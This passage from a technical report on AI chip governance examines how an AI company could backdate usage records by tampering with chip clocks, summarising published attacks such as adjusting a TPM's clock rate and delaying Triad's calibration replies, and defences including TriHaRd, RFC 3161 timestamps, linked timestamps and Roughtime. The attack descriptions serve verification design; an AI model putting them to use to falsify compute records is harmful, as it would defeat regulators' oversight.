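Nasrullah and Anwar start from four properties of a good clock: it only moves forward, runs at a constant rate, matches the rate of a reference clock, and counts from the same starting point as the reference. They then sort attacks by which of these properties each attack violates. In "time travel", the clock jumps backwards or forwards. In "time warping", it runs too fast or too slow. "Increased uncertainty" makes the clock less precise without changing its average speed.

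Setting the host computer's clock to 29 June on 3 July is time travel. Nasrullah and Anwar give a similar example, in which someone sets their device's clock back to before the other side added unfavourable clauses to an online contract, then signs it. Slowing the clock's pulse is time warping. The shutdown in May falls between the two, because the clock stops and then continues at the right speed. Since the clock never moves backwards, checking that dates only increase would not detect the shutdown.

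Attacks that increase the clock's uncertainty are the least useful class for an owner who wants to backdate records by days. They could help near a deadline if a verifier had to accept any date within a wide margin of error.

### A security chip with an adjustable clock

Many computers already contain a small security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which stores keys and signs statements about the machine. It also has a clock and can sign the time, so it seems suitable for dating entries in a usage log.

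The TPM standard includes a command to change the speed of this clock. *tpm2_clockrateadjust(1)*, a manual page for the common TPM software tpm2-tools, describes the command as a way to match real time better, and lists three step sizes for speeding the clock up or slowing it down. The command needs authorisation, but the TPM owner's is enough, according to tpm2-tss' *Esys_ClockRateAdjust(3)*. In a data centre, the owner would normally be the company that runs the machines.

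*An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) cites the TPM specification to show that an attacker who owns the TPM can configure its clock to run up to 32.5% faster or slower than real time. The clock could therefore gain or lose up to 7.8 hours a day. If a chip owner used the slowest setting, the clock would be four days behind after 12.3 days, and the TPM's signatures on the false times would be genuine.

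Some firmware TPMs don't have this weakness because they don't support the command, according to a comment in a Launchpad bug report. A verifier would have to find out whether a machine's TPM supports it. The command makes sense on an office computer, where the owner wants the clock to be right, but for a usage log, only the verifier or the manufacturer should be able to adjust the clock.

### Experiments with clocks in protected environments

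A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that shields a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Intel's SGX protects individual programs, called enclaves. Cloud customers can run enclaves on machines whose operator they don't trust. That operator also controls the machine's clock, so researchers who want trustworthy time in an enclave face much the same problem as a verifier of usage records. Their experiments used general-purpose processors, not AI chips.

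Bettinger and colleagues note that Intel used to provide a trusted-time function for enclaves but deprecated it in 2020. The operating system passed the time source's responses to the enclave, so a hostile operating system could delay them.

**T3E.** In 2023 Hamidy, Philippaerts and Joosen published T3E, which takes the time from a TPM. The operating system can delay the TPM's timestamps, so T3E lets an enclave use each one only a limited number of times before it has to wait for a new one. Delays therefore slow the program down, and its users may notice.

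Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer object that this works only if a user gives up waiting. Otherwise the attacker can make the delay, and therefore the error, as long as they like. This objection is stronger for a usage log, because the chip's owner is often its only user and would have no reason to complain. Bettinger and colleagues add that the right number of uses depends on the program, its workload and the hardware. T3E also relies on the TPM's clock, which can be adjusted.

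*Triad* (Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer, 2023) keeps time with the processor's own counter. An enclave on newer SGX processors can read this counter directly, and the operating system can't alter it as long as the enclave keeps running. But the operating system can interrupt the enclave at any moment, and the enclave can't measure how long the interruption lasted.

Triad runs three enclaves on separate machines in a local network. After an interruption, an enclave discards its own time and gets the current time from one of the others. If all three have been interrupted, they get the time from an outside server.

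To detect changes in the counter's speed, each enclave also counts how many additions the processor completes in two milliseconds, and shuts down if the count differs from the expected number by more than 5%. If the same external oscillator drives both the counter and the processor core, this check would not detect a slowdown of the oscillator, because both would slow equally.

During a 500-second test, the enclaves took about 307 million readings from their own counters, about 1,730 from each other, and only one from the outside server. Each clock's average error was below half a millisecond, and the largest error was 28 milliseconds. Fernandez and colleagues advise users to treat events within tens of milliseconds of each other as simultaneous. They did not test the system under attack.

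**The attack on Triad.** Bettinger and colleagues did that two years later. Triad's code was not public, so they wrote their own version from the published description and ran three enclaves and a time server on one 32-core machine. Even without an attack, the clocks typically drifted by about 110 ppm, and in one case by 210 ppm, compared with the usual tolerance of 15 ppm for computers that synchronise over the internet. Bettinger and colleagues attribute the difference to Triad's calibration, which measures the counter's speed over about a second, whereas ordinary synchronisation takes between 16 seconds and 36 hours.

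The short calibration also made the attack possible. An enclave measures how fast its counter runs by sending the time server two kinds of request. The server answers one kind immediately and the other after one second. The difference between the two pulse counts should equal the number of pulses in one second, since the network delay is the same in both and cancels out.

The attacker can't read the encrypted requests, but can tell them apart by how long the answers take. Bettinger and colleagues delayed each one-second answer by 0.1 seconds. The enclave therefore counted 1.1 seconds of pulses as one second's worth, and calculated that its counter ran at 3,191 MHz instead of the true 2,900 MHz. Its clock then lost 91 milliseconds every second, or about 2.2 hours a day. At that rate, an owner could put the clock four days behind in 44 days.

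Delaying the immediate answers had the opposite effect, and the clock gained 113 milliseconds every second. This error spread to the other machines, because a Triad enclave adopts any time it receives that is later than its own. Bettinger and colleagues therefore consider the fast clock the more serious problem. But the slow clock is the dangerous one for backdating, because an owner can backdate a chip's records with an error that affects only the attacked machine.

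The attacked enclave corrected its slow clock from the other enclaves after each interruption. When it was interrupted often, its clock never fell more than about 150 milliseconds behind. But the owner controls the operating system and can keep interruptions rare. On a processor core that the researchers had isolated, most interruptions came 5.4 minutes apart.

**TriHaRd.** Some of the same researchers then designed a replacement. Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2026), in *TriHaRd*, change Triad in these ways:

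- Calibration takes much longer, for example 100 seconds, so a short delay has little effect on the result.
- Each enclave compares its clock with the time server regularly, for example every 64 seconds, and may be off by at most 15 ppm of that interval, which is 960 microseconds.
- Enclaves use each other's clocks only as a check and never copy the time from one another.
- An enclave repeats this check after at most 1.5 seconds, even if nothing has interrupted it.
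- If the counter jumps by more than 100 microseconds during an interruption, the enclave raises an alarm.

An enclave that fails a check stops giving out the time. Without an attack, the clocks on a single machine stayed within 50 microseconds of the reference. On separate machines in Microsoft's cloud they stayed within a millisecond, while Triad's clocks were off by tens of milliseconds or even seconds.

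The researchers then attacked one of three enclaves on a single machine, using a deliberately slow clock that jumped forward just before each check. The clock's error stayed below 130 microseconds, whereas the slow-clock attack on Triad made its clock lose 93 milliseconds every second in the same test. The attacked enclave was available only 60% of the time, which also made the attack easy to notice. When the researchers tried a fast clock, the enclave stopped giving out the time as soon as it exceeded the limit.

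### How an AI chip's owner differs from these attackers

TriHaRd is good evidence that a protected program can keep accurate time even when the operating system is hostile. But its guarantees depend on assumptions that may not hold if an AI company wants to backdate its records.

The attacker may control only a minority of the machines, but in a data centre one company usually controls all of them. It could slow every clock equally, so that the machines agree on the wrong time. The only remaining check would be the outside time server, and the company controls the connection to it. A verifier might solve this by installing its own sealed clock in the data centre and requiring each chip to agree with it.

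Both Triad and TriHaRd also assume that the attacker wants the service to keep running. That is realistic for a cloud provider with paying customers, but an owner who switches off a single chip for four days in May loses little service. TriHaRd would rightly withhold the time until the chip had checked with the server again, but in a data centre that stays offline for security reasons, the chip would never get its clock back.

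The experiments don't cover physical attacks either. Triad's and TriHaRd's threat models assume that the attacker controls software and the network, but that the processor, its counter and its oscillator are sound. These models don't cover an owner with a signal generator.

Newer processors can protect whole virtual machines instead of single programs. Bettinger and colleagues describe how two of these systems, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, also protect the counter. With TDX, the processor detects when the host has shifted a protected virtual machine's counter and reports an error when the virtual machine resumes. With SEV-SNP, changes by the host don't affect the counter of other virtual machines, which keeps rising steadily. But a whole operating system now has to be trustworthy, and it is harder to audit than a small enclave.

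These features matter for AI because Nvidia's confidential computing, which protects work on its GPUs, relies on a trusted environment on the host processor. Petrie and Aarne described it in April 2025 as an early release with no claim to withstand sophisticated physical tampering. A usage log built from existing parts could take its time from the host's protected counter. That would stop the owner from changing the time through software, but the counter would still need an outside date after every restart.

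Getting the time safely from a protected clock to an ordinary program is a separate problem. Nasrullah and Anwar addressed it in *Trusted Timing Services with TIMEGUARD*, using a development board with an Arm processor. In their slower mode, a program triggers a hardware signal that goes straight to the protected software, so the operating system can neither block the request nor delay the answer. In the faster mode, programs read the counter directly, and a watchdog periodically checks the counter for tampering. The system was accurate to a microsecond when using 3.9% of processor time, and to tens of milliseconds when using 1.2%.

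AI chips could avoid most of this difficulty. If the protected firmware both keeps the clock and writes the usage records, the time never has to pass through software the owner controls.

### What the chip-governance proposals require

O'Gara and colleagues want a real-time clock on AI chips so that licences can expire. Under such a scheme, a chip would work only with a current licence from a regulator. Without a clock, an owner could collect licences and use them all at once later. Slowing the clock would also benefit an owner, because each licence would last longer.

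Petrie and Aarne list "accurate timekeeping" among flexHEG's design goals because some guarantees depend on time, such as the three-month delay for outside data. Their description of the guarantee processor doesn't include a drift bound, an oscillator type or a rule for what should happen after a power cut.

An earlier memo on the same idea, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), goes slightly further. It requires a real-time clock that the tamper detection covers and that resists "any clock-specific tampering attacks". It doesn't name these attacks or explain how to resist them. According to the memo, a concerted effort could produce convincing prototypes of the whole system by the end of 2025.

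Other parts of the flexHEG proposals would help protect a clock, although they have a different purpose. Petrie and Aarne suggest sensors for lasers, sudden voltage changes, temperature and how fast the temperature changes, which cover several of the attacks on oscillators. They also suggest a battery to keep the sensors working when someone disconnects the power, and the memo considers supplying power even during shipment. The same battery could keep a clock running. With the oscillator, counter and battery all inside the enclosure, an owner would have to break in to replace the pulse or stop the count.

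Petrie and Aarne also propose using guarantee processors from three manufacturers and going by the majority when they disagree. If each had its own oscillator, a clock slowed by a fault or a hidden flaw would stand out against the other two.

### Clocks with a drift limit in the rules

For years, cinemas have used clocks that their owners can't freely change. Film studios send a cinema an encrypted film and a key that works only between certain dates. A cinema that could set its clock back could keep showing the film after its licence ended.

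Digital Cinema Initiatives, a joint venture of the large Hollywood studios, includes rules for the clock in its specification for cinema equipment. The manufacturer sets the clock, and the cinema may then adjust it by at most six minutes in a calendar year. The equipment must log each adjustment. The clock must be accurate to within 30 seconds a month, or about 12 ppm. Its battery must last at least five years and be replaceable without the clock losing the time.

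EU law has similar rules for digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers spend at the wheel. The 2002 technical rules let the clock drift by at most two seconds a day, or 23 ppm, and require it to keep time through a power cut of up to 12 months. Users may adjust it by at most one minute, no more than once every seven days, or about 52 minutes a year. Approved workshops can set it freely when they calibrate the device.

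AI chips would most need the rule on power cuts, since stopping the counter is the quickest way to make a clock late. The limits on adjustment would also be easy to copy. The cinema rules allow about 12 minutes a year of drift and adjustment combined. An owner who stayed within those limits would need about 480 years to put a clock four days behind. To do it sooner, the owner would have to defeat the tamper protection or let the battery run out.

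## Signed timestamps from an authority under RFC 3161

Even a well-protected clock needs an outside date after a power cut, and a verifier who suspects that the owner has broken into the clock has no reason to accept its dates. A timestamping authority, which is an outside service, can help with both problems. It receives the hash of a record and signs the hash together with the current time. The signed statement, or token, shows that the record existed no later than that time.

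*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) defines the usual format for these tokens. Engineers call it RFC 3161, its number in the Request for Comments series, which includes the internet's technical standards.

### One request and its token

In the running example, the chip finishes the covered work on 3 July at 10:00, but the owner has set its clock back, so the chip writes and signs a record dated 29 June, 10:00. The exchange with the authority has four steps:

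1. The chip hashes the signed record, picks a nonce, and sends both to the authority over the owner's network. The request contains neither the record nor the requester's name, so the authority learns nothing about the work.
2. The authority checks that it knows the hash function and that the hash has the right length. The protocol forbids it to examine the hash any further. If its time source is down, it returns an error.
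3. The authority puts the hash, the nonce and the time into a token and signs it with a key that it uses only for timestamps.
4. The chip checks the signature, the hash and the nonce, and whether anyone has revoked the authority's certificate. It then stores the token with the record.

| Field | Content of the example token |
|---|---|
| Policy | The number of the rulebook that the authority follows |
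| Hash | SHA-256, with the 32 bytes that the chip sent |
| Serial number | 48213, which this authority never uses again |
| Time | 3 July, 10:00:05 UTC |
| Accuracy | 1 second |
| Ordering flag | False |
| Nonce | 5502, copied from the request |

The accuracy field turns the time into a range. The authority made this token between 10:00:04 and 10:00:06, so the latest-time bound is 10:00:06. The field is optional, and if it is missing, the verifier has to look for the accuracy in the authority's policy.

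If the ordering flag is true, the verifier can always order the authority's tokens by their times. If it is false, the verifier can order two tokens only when their times differ by more than the sum of their accuracies, which would be two seconds here. A usage log hardly needs the flag, because the hash chain already orders the entries.

The nonce lets the chip check that a reply is fresh, which matters if the chip sets its clock from the token. It adds nothing to the verifier's evidence, because if the owner replayed an old token for the same hash, that token would still correctly show that the record existed at the earlier time. Adams and colleagues also advise a client without its own clock to distrust slow replies.

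### Why the verifier has to set a deadline

The example token doesn't contradict the false date, because a network failure could explain the delay. If the verifier accepts tokens of any age, the owner can keep the false date.

Suppose instead that every record needs a token, and that the token may come at most a delay D after the date in the record. The other terms are:

- w is the written date.
- T is the true time at which the chip made the record.
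- g is the time in the token, and a is its accuracy.

Suppose the owner creates a record at time T but writes the time w in it, and the authority's timestamp gives the time g with accuracy a. The authority can only stamp a record that exists, so T ≤ g + a. The verifier accepts the record only if g + a ≤ w + D, where D is the longest delay it allows. Together these give T − w ≤ D, so the owner can backdate a record by at most D.

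With a one-hour delay, the earliest date the record of 3 July could carry is 3 July, 09:00:06. The owner can't get an earlier token because nobody could compute the record's hash before the record existed.

Allowing an hour between a record's claimed time and its token still lets an owner backdate work across a deadline at midnight on 30 June. The owner could do covered work at 00:30 on 1 July, date it 23:45 on 30 June, and get the token by 00:45. To prevent this, the verifier could use the token's time for records near a deadline, but some honest work done just before midnight would then be dated after it.

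The verifier also has to reject records without tokens, or treat them as made on the day it received them. Otherwise the owner could backdate a record by not requesting a token for it.

The right delay depends on how long a network failure the verifier will excuse. A one-hour delay would penalise many honest owners, while a one-week delay would permit the four-day shift. For sites with poor connections, ETSI, a European standards body, describes an arrangement in which the authority installs a timestamping unit in the customer's building and manages it remotely. This would shorten the outages, but the authority's clock and key would sit in the owner's building and need the same physical protection as the chip's own clock.

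A timestamp token issued on time can still support a false record if the owner has extracted the chip's signing key and writes the record before doing the work. On 29 June the owner could write a record of covered work, have it stamped within the hour, and do the work on 3 July, and the token would be genuine. This method fails if each record must contain a hash of the resulting model weights, as in Shavit's scheme, because the owner can't know on 29 June what weights the work will produce. A record that lists only chip-hours would not prevent it.

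### The premises behind a token

Four premises support the inference that the record existed by 3 July, 10:00:06:

1. Nobody can find two records with the same hash.
2. Only the authority can sign with its key.
3. The authority's clock was right.
4. The authority was honest about what its clock showed.

An owner who could find two records with the same hash could have a harmless one stamped and later show the verifier the other. Adams and colleagues used the hash functions SHA-1 and MD5 as examples in 2001, and researchers have since found such collisions for both. Nobody has found one for SHA-256, and authorities should refuse requests that use weak functions. The owner would also have to prepare both records before the stamping, since matching an existing record's hash is much harder than finding any two records that match. Haber and Stornetta add that both documents have to make sense.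 Collisions usually need random-looking text, and a usage record that the chip fills in using a rigid format leaves little room for it.

Anyone who steals the authority's key can sign a timestamp giving any time for any hash. Authorities therefore keep their keys in tamper-resistant hardware. The remaining risk is like that of an owner extracting a chip's key, except that the owner does not possess the authority's hardware.

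The authority's clock could be wrong because of a fault or tampering with its time source. But if the clock were four days behind, the authority would misdate all its customers' documents, and some of them would notice. An error of a few seconds hardly matters to a verifier who allows an hour of error.

The weakest assumption is that the authority is honest. Customers pay the authority, and an AI company with 100,000 chips could be a very large customer. The authority risks its reputation if it lies, but no one could detect the lie from the token alone.

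### Signing first or timestamping first

In the exchange above, the chip signed the record and then had it stamped. It could instead have the content stamped first, then sign the content and token together. Birkholz, Fossati and Riechert define both orders in RFC 9921, *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Header Parameter for Timestamp Tokens*, published in February 2026. COSE is a compact format for signed messages that suits small devices.

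| | Sign, then timestamp | Timestamp, then sign |
|---|---|---|
| What the authority stamps | Hash of the signature | Hash of the content |
| Where the token goes | Outside the signed part | Inside the signed part |
| What the token proves | The signature existed by the token's time | The content existed by the token's time |
| What remains open | How long before the token the chip signed | How long after the token the chip signed |

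The order of signing and stamping matters if the signing key leaks. Suppose the owner gets a record's content stamped on 29 June, extracts the chip's key on 2 July, and signs the record on 3 July. A verifier who mistook the token's time for the signing time would believe that the chip signed the record before the key was extracted. Birkholz and colleagues warn that this confusion could lead a verifier to accept signatures made after the key was revoked. They tell verifiers to date a signature only by a token that covers the signature.

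A chip should sign each usage record before getting it timestamped, so that the timestamp shows the verifier that the complete, signed record existed by that time. If the chip timestamps its log head instead of each record, the log head should cover the newest entry's signature as well as its content.

Timestamping a document before signing it is meant for documents that go into a public log that stores only their signed parts. The log would drop a token outside the signed part.

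Signing first lets anyone who handles the record remove or replace the token. The chip can prevent this by copying each token into its next log entry. The copy also shows that the next entry was made after the token was issued, because nobody can predict the authority's signature. If the verifier requires the copied token to be recent, the owner can't prepare a record on 28 June and date it 3 July. After an idle period, the chip would first log an empty entry and have it stamped to get a recent token.

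Haber and Stornetta had a similar idea for telephone switches. Each call would have to include linking data from the call before it, which would set an earliest and a latest possible time for each call. They noted that a timestamp alone is evidence only against backdating, since people can hold on to a document before submitting it.

### An authority that lies or loses its key

If a thief steals an authority's key, the authority must have its certificate revoked, and verifiers can no longer trust any token signed with that key, including genuine ones. If the authority merely retires a key, older tokens remain valid as long as the revocation notice gives the reason. Without a reason, verifiers must treat every token signed with that key as invalid.

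This could give an owner a motive to leak an authority's key. If the verifier went back to trusting the chip's own dates after a leak, it would accept the owner's false dates. Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority keep a list of every token it has issued, which would expose a forged one, or that the customer get a second token from another authority. The list doesn't help against a dishonest authority, which can add to it.

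**Linked timestamps.** Haber and Stornetta wanted a service that could not issue a false time even if it tried. Their service includes part of each customer's request in the next customer's certificate. Certificate number n is

C(n) = (n, t(n), id(n), y(n); L(n))

where t(n) is the time, id(n) is the customer's number, y(n) is the hash that the customer submitted, and L(n) is the linking information from the previous certificate:

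L(n) = (t(n−1), id(n−1), y(n−1), H(L(n−1)))

H is a hash function. The service signs C(n), sends it to the customer, and later tells the customer who came next.

For example, the service might issue certificate 501 to a bank on 29 June and certificate 502 to a law firm a minute later. If a chip owner bribed the service on 3 July to issue a certificate dated 29 June, the new certificate would have to come between two existing ones. But the law firm's certificate already contains the bank's hash, not the owner's. A verifier who asked the holders of the neighbouring certificates for copies would discover the fraud.

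The service could still invent a chain of fake neighbours long enough that the verifier gives up asking. Publishing the chain's latest hash makes this much harder, because an invented chain would have to lead to the published hash. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), the company Surety has run such a chain since 1995, and photographs from 2018 show Haber with the chain's latest hash in the New York Times.

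Linking doesn't depend on signatures, so a thief with the service's key can't insert a certificate. However, it relies on customers to keep their certificates. In a second version, each certificate contains data from the previous k requests, so a verifier can ask any of the next k customers. Linking shows only that a request came between its neighbours, so it works best for a busy service.

RFC 3161 doesn't require an authority to link its tokens to one another. It requires each token's serial number to be unique, but the numbers don't have to be consecutive, so a verifier can't tell from them whether the authority has inserted a backdated token.

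A verifier can also require one token from each of several authorities that are unlikely to conspire. Suppose an owner shows three tokens for the record dated 29 June. A bribed authority gave the time as 29 June, 10:01, and two honest ones gave 3 July, 10:01 and 10:02. A verifier who assumes that at most one authority is dishonest should ignore the earliest token and use the second, 3 July, 10:01. If up to f authorities might be dishonest, the verifier should use the (f + 1)th earliest token. At least one of the first f + 1 tokens must come from an honest authority, and its time is no later than the one the verifier uses, so the record existed by then. The verifier can allow for an outage at one authority by asking for three tokens and accepting two.

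The authorities must be independent, which may be hard to check. A verifier who had required tokens from both WoSign and StartCom would have relied on a single company. Under a treaty between rival states, each side could run its own authority and insist on a token from it.

Haber and Stornetta proposed a version in which a public formula uses the document's hash to pick k people from a large pool, and all of them sign the hash with the time. If a fraction ε of the pool is dishonest, a cheat has to try about ε^−k documents to find one whose signers are all dishonest. With half the pool dishonest and 80 signers, that is 2^80 attempts, or about 10^24. If 90% were dishonest, about 530 signers would give the same protection.

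A chip regulator would probably have a few dozen authorities at most and ask three of them to sign. If half of the authorities were dishonest, an owner with the chip's key would need about eight attempts to get three dishonest signers, changing the record slightly each time. Naming the authorities in advance would be simpler and safer.

### What European rules require

Under *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), a timestamp from an approved provider, called a qualified timestamp, is presumed to show the correct date and time. Someone who disputes the time would have to produce evidence against it. The presumption covers only the time in the token, so it would not help an owner prove that a record with a token dated 3 July is from 29 June.

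The article *Requirements for qualified electronic time stamps* requires an accurate time source linked to UTC, the international time standard, and the provider's signature or seal. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025) sets out the details by adopting two ETSI standards with some changes. Providers that follow the modified standards are presumed to comply, but others may prove compliance in another way.

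One of the two is ETSI's *Policy and Security Requirements for Trust Service Providers issuing Time-Stamps* (2025). The draft of January 2025, six months before ETSI adopted the final version, set these duties for the provider:

- Keep the clock within one second of UTC, and trace it to one of the laboratories that maintain UTC.
- Stop issuing timestamps if the clock drifts or jumps outside the declared accuracy.
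- Log every synchronisation and recalibration of the clock, and every time it loses synchronisation.
- After a suspected key theft or clock failure, tell customers what happened. In serious cases, also publish information that identifies the affected timestamps.

The European Commission added requirements for a scan for security weaknesses at least every quarter and a penetration test at least once a year. The signing key must stay in certified hardware. EU law also requires an outside body to audit each qualified provider at least every two years.

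The other standard, ETSI's *Electronic Signatures and Infrastructures (ESI); Time-stamping protocol and time-stamp token profiles* (2016), narrows the token format by requiring the accuracy field and requiring the ordering flag to be false or absent. Many public services don't follow these rules. For example, a sample token in RFC 9921, taken from a free service, has no accuracy field and sets the ordering flag to true. A verifier should list the authorities it accepts, because a valid RFC 3161 token may come from a service with no audits.

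One-second accuracy is far better than a chip log needs, since the shift in the running example is 345,600 seconds. The audits and the logs of clock changes matter more because they address the authority's honesty, but they don't guarantee it, since WoSign also had auditors.

### Records that must last for decades

RFC 9921 includes a token that the free service issued on 29 August 2025. The ten-year certificate for the service's key expired on 11 March 2026, about six months later. Regulators may want to keep usage records much longer than that.

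A token can still be accurate after its certificate expires, but it becomes hard to check. The organisation that issued the certificate usually stops reporting whether it has been revoked, so a later verifier can't easily rule out that someone stole the key. Under ETSI's draft, a verifier may still rely on the token if nobody has stolen the key and both the hash function and the signature method remain secure. After twenty years, it could be difficult to prove that nobody has stolen the key.

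Haber and Stornetta proposed renewing a timestamp before it becomes unreliable. Suppose authority A stamps a record in 2026 and A's certificate expires in 2036. In 2035, authority B stamps the record and A's token together. A verifier in 2040 first checks B's token, which shows that A's token already existed in 2035. A's certificate was still valid then and nobody could forge its tokens, so the verifier can accept the 2026 date. Someone has to renew the timestamp again before B's certificate expires.

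The new token should cover the record itself as well as the old token. The old token contains only the record's hash, so if someone later broke SHA-256, a new token over the old one alone would protect a hash that might match several records. The archive would have to hash all its records with a stronger function and have the results timestamped before SHA-256 is broken. Haber and Stornetta point out that breaking a hash function would cast doubt on every earlier timestamp that relied on it, whereas earlier electronic bank transfers would remain valid.

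Adams and colleagues recommend renewal only if authentic copies of the old revocation lists are available, because these show that the key was still good at the time. Otherwise they recommend having the token notarised.

The number of renewals depends on how long the authority's certificates last. In an example from ETSI's draft, the authority signs with a key for one year and the certificate is valid for four, so a token issued on the last day of signing is easy to check for three more years. Keeping that token easy to check for 30 years would take about ten renewals.

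Renewal requires no secret, so anyone with copies of the records and tokens can do it. A verifier that expects disputes should keep its own copies and renew the tokens itself, because an owner with something to hide might let them lapse.

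## Roughtime and proof that a time server was wrong

A verifier can't tell from an RFC 3161 token alone whether the authority lied about the time. Google engineers designed Roughtime, which became public in 2016, partly so that clients could catch a server that gives the wrong time. The client queries several servers in turn and builds each request from the previous response. If the servers' times contradict each other, the client has signed evidence of the contradiction that anyone can check later.

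### One request and one answer

In the current version of the protocol, by Ladd and Dansarie, the chip sends a server a request with a nonce of 32 random bytes. The server hashes the whole request, combines the hash with those of other clients' requests in a Merkle tree, and signs the root together with the time. It sends each client the signed root and time, and the hashes needed to connect that client's request to the root. Because the request contains the nonce, the chip can verify that the answer is fresh.

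The tree saves work, because signing is slow compared with hashing and one signature can serve many clients. Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on the protocol, expected batches of 32 or 64 requests, according to a mailing-list exchange with Todd (2016), in *OpenTimestamps*. An answer from a batch of 64 might look like this:

| Part of the answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Midpoint | 3 July, 10:00:05 UTC |
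| Radius | 3 seconds |
| Merkle root | 32 bytes that cover this request and 63 others |
| Path | Six hashes, 192 bytes |
| Delegated key | Valid from 9 June to 16 July |
| Signatures | One by the delegated key on the time and root, one by the long-term key on the delegated key |

The midpoint and radius are in whole seconds. The server must make sure that the true time is within the radius of the midpoint when it processes the request, which in this example means between 10:00:02 and 10:00:08. Servers without information about leap seconds, the extra seconds that timekeepers occasionally add to UTC, should use a radius of at least 3 seconds.

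Each server has a long-term key, which clients know in advance, and a delegated key, which signs the answers. The operator can keep the long-term key offline and use it only to certify a new delegated key from time to time. In a sample from Ladd and Dansarie, the delegated keys are valid for about 37 days. The client checks that the midpoint falls within the delegated key's validity period.

Roughtime suits a chip that has lost power and doesn't know the date. A device needs the date to check whether an ordinary certificate has expired, so one without a clock can't safely use most secure time services. A Roughtime client needs only a list of servers and their long-term public keys, which the manufacturer could store in the firmware.

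Servers should also send a few broken answers on purpose, for example with a wrong time and an invalid signature, to expose clients that don't check signatures. The chip has to discard these and ask again. Servers must never send a wrong time with valid signatures.

### Three servers, one of them an hour slow

The client picks at least three servers at random from its list and asks them one after another. The first nonce is random. Each later nonce is

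nonce = H(previous answer ‖ rand)

where H is the first 32 bytes of a SHA-512 hash, ‖ means joining the two strings, and rand is a fresh random value of 32 bytes, which keeps the nonce from looking any different from a random one. Since nobody could compute the nonce before the previous answer existed, the chain proves the order in which the servers signed.

The client then takes every pair of answers i and j, where i came before j, and checks that

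m(i) − r(i) ≤ m(j) + r(j)

where m is the midpoint and r is the radius. The earliest time that answer i allows must not be later than the latest time that answer j allows. If it is, the two servers can't both be right.

Suppose that, starting at 10:00, a chip asks servers A, B and C for the time, goes through them twice, and gets an answer every second. All three report an uncertainty radius of 3 seconds, but A's clock is an hour slow.

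| Answer | Server | Midpoint | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 09:00:00 | 08:59:57 to 09:00:03 |
| 2 | B | 10:00:01 | 09:59:58 to 10:00:04 |
| 3 | C | 10:00:02 | 09:59:59 to 10:00:05 |
| 4 | A | 09:00:03 | 09:00:00 to 09:00:06 |
| 5 | B | 10:00:04 | 10:00:01 to 10:00:07 |
| 6 | C | 10:00:05 | 10:00:02 to 10:00:08 |

The first round of answers passes because A's 09:00:00 and B's 10:00:01 would both be true if the chip had waited an hour between them. In the second round, A signs 09:00:03 after B has signed 10:00:01, and no delay can explain that. The check on answers 2 and 4 fails because 09:59:58 is later than 09:00:06, and the check on answers 3 and 4 fails for the same reason. The other 13 pairs pass.

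Ladd and Dansarie have clients repeat the sequence to catch such cases. The second round also catches a fast server at the end of the list. If C, the last server, were an hour fast, the first round would pass, but in the second round A would sign 10:00:03 after C had signed 11:00:02, which is a contradiction.

Roughtime does not detect small errors. If two answers each have a radius of 3 seconds, their midpoints can be out of order by up to 6 seconds and still pass the consistency check. A dishonest server could also give a radius of four days, which almost no other answer would contradict. The protocol sets no upper limit on the radius, so a verifier should reject answers with a radius above, for example, 10 seconds.

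### What a malfeasance report proves

When a check fails, the client can send a malfeasance report to whoever maintains its list of servers. For each answer, the report contains the request, the signed answer, the server's long-term public key and the random value used to compute the nonce. A third party can recompute the nonces, check the signatures and repeat the comparison without trusting the client.

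The report proves that at least one server signed a wrong time, but the hashes and signatures can't show which. In the example, A may have been an hour slow, or B and C may both have been an hour fast. A was probably wrong, because one faulty server is more likely than two with the same fault, but this assumes that B and C are independent.

Ladd and Dansarie's sample report shows why the evidence needs careful reading. It contains three answers, each with a radius of 3 seconds. The first server signed 18:26:11 UTC on 16 March 2026, while the second and third signed the same time on 15 March. The accompanying text wrongly identifies the third server, instead of the first, as the one that disagrees with the other two.

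The evidence is stronger if a server contradicts itself. *Misbehaving server* (Terashima, 2019) presents what was, to Terashima's knowledge, the first proof of a Roughtime server misbehaving in real use. A client asked five servers for the time twice, about five minutes apart. In the first round, all five agreed on 11:20 on 6 July, Pacific time. In the second, four signed 11:25 on 6 July, but ticktock.mixmin.net signed 08:30 on 4 July. Its second answer was earlier than its first, so at least one of the two was wrong, regardless of whether the other servers were right.

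The operator, Steve Crook, explained the error within hours of Terashima's post. The server ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, which got its time from a GPS receiver but had no clock that kept running without power. After a software update and a reboot, it started with an old date, and the error was too large for the program that normally corrects the clock to fix. A chip whose counter resumes from a saved value has the same weakness. Crook concluded that the Roughtime server should stay off after a reboot until the clock is right.

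A report doesn't show whether a server gave the wrong time by accident or on purpose. Google's *Roughtime Ecosystem* therefore describes an auditor service that confirms that a chain of answers contains a contradiction, then passes it to a human for analysis.

A client can't make an honest server look wrong by delaying messages. The check fails only when a later answer gives an earlier time, and delay puts more real time between the answers, which moves the later midpoint later. But an AI company that benefits from a slow time server has no reason to report it, so a verifier of usage records would need the server's answers themselves.

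### Putting the answers into a usage log

An RFC 3161 authority signs a record's hash, while a Roughtime server signs a value that depends on the client's nonce. The client may build that nonce from anything that looks random, including a record's hash.

Todd, who develops the timestamping service OpenTimestamps, pointed this out soon after Roughtime appeared, calling a Roughtime answer "ultimately a trusted timestamp on a digest". Langley replied that the designers had noticed the possibility but had no plans to use it. Riechert (2021) made the same observation in *Comparison to RFC 3161*, describing this use as an abuse of the nonce and Roughtime as a more efficient alternative to RFC 3161 because of its batch signatures.

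This gives a latest-time bound. For an earliest-time bound, somebody has to put a Roughtime answer into the record. The developer miunau (2022) describes a similar idea for photographs in *New roughtime server, some questions*. The QR Date project displays a signed date as a QR code so that it appears in photos and videos taken at the scene, and miunau thought Roughtime was a "perfect fit" as the time source.

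Nobody appears to have proposed combining the two for an AI chip's usage log, but the protocol seems to allow it without any change:

1. The chip writes entry 40 and computes the log head.
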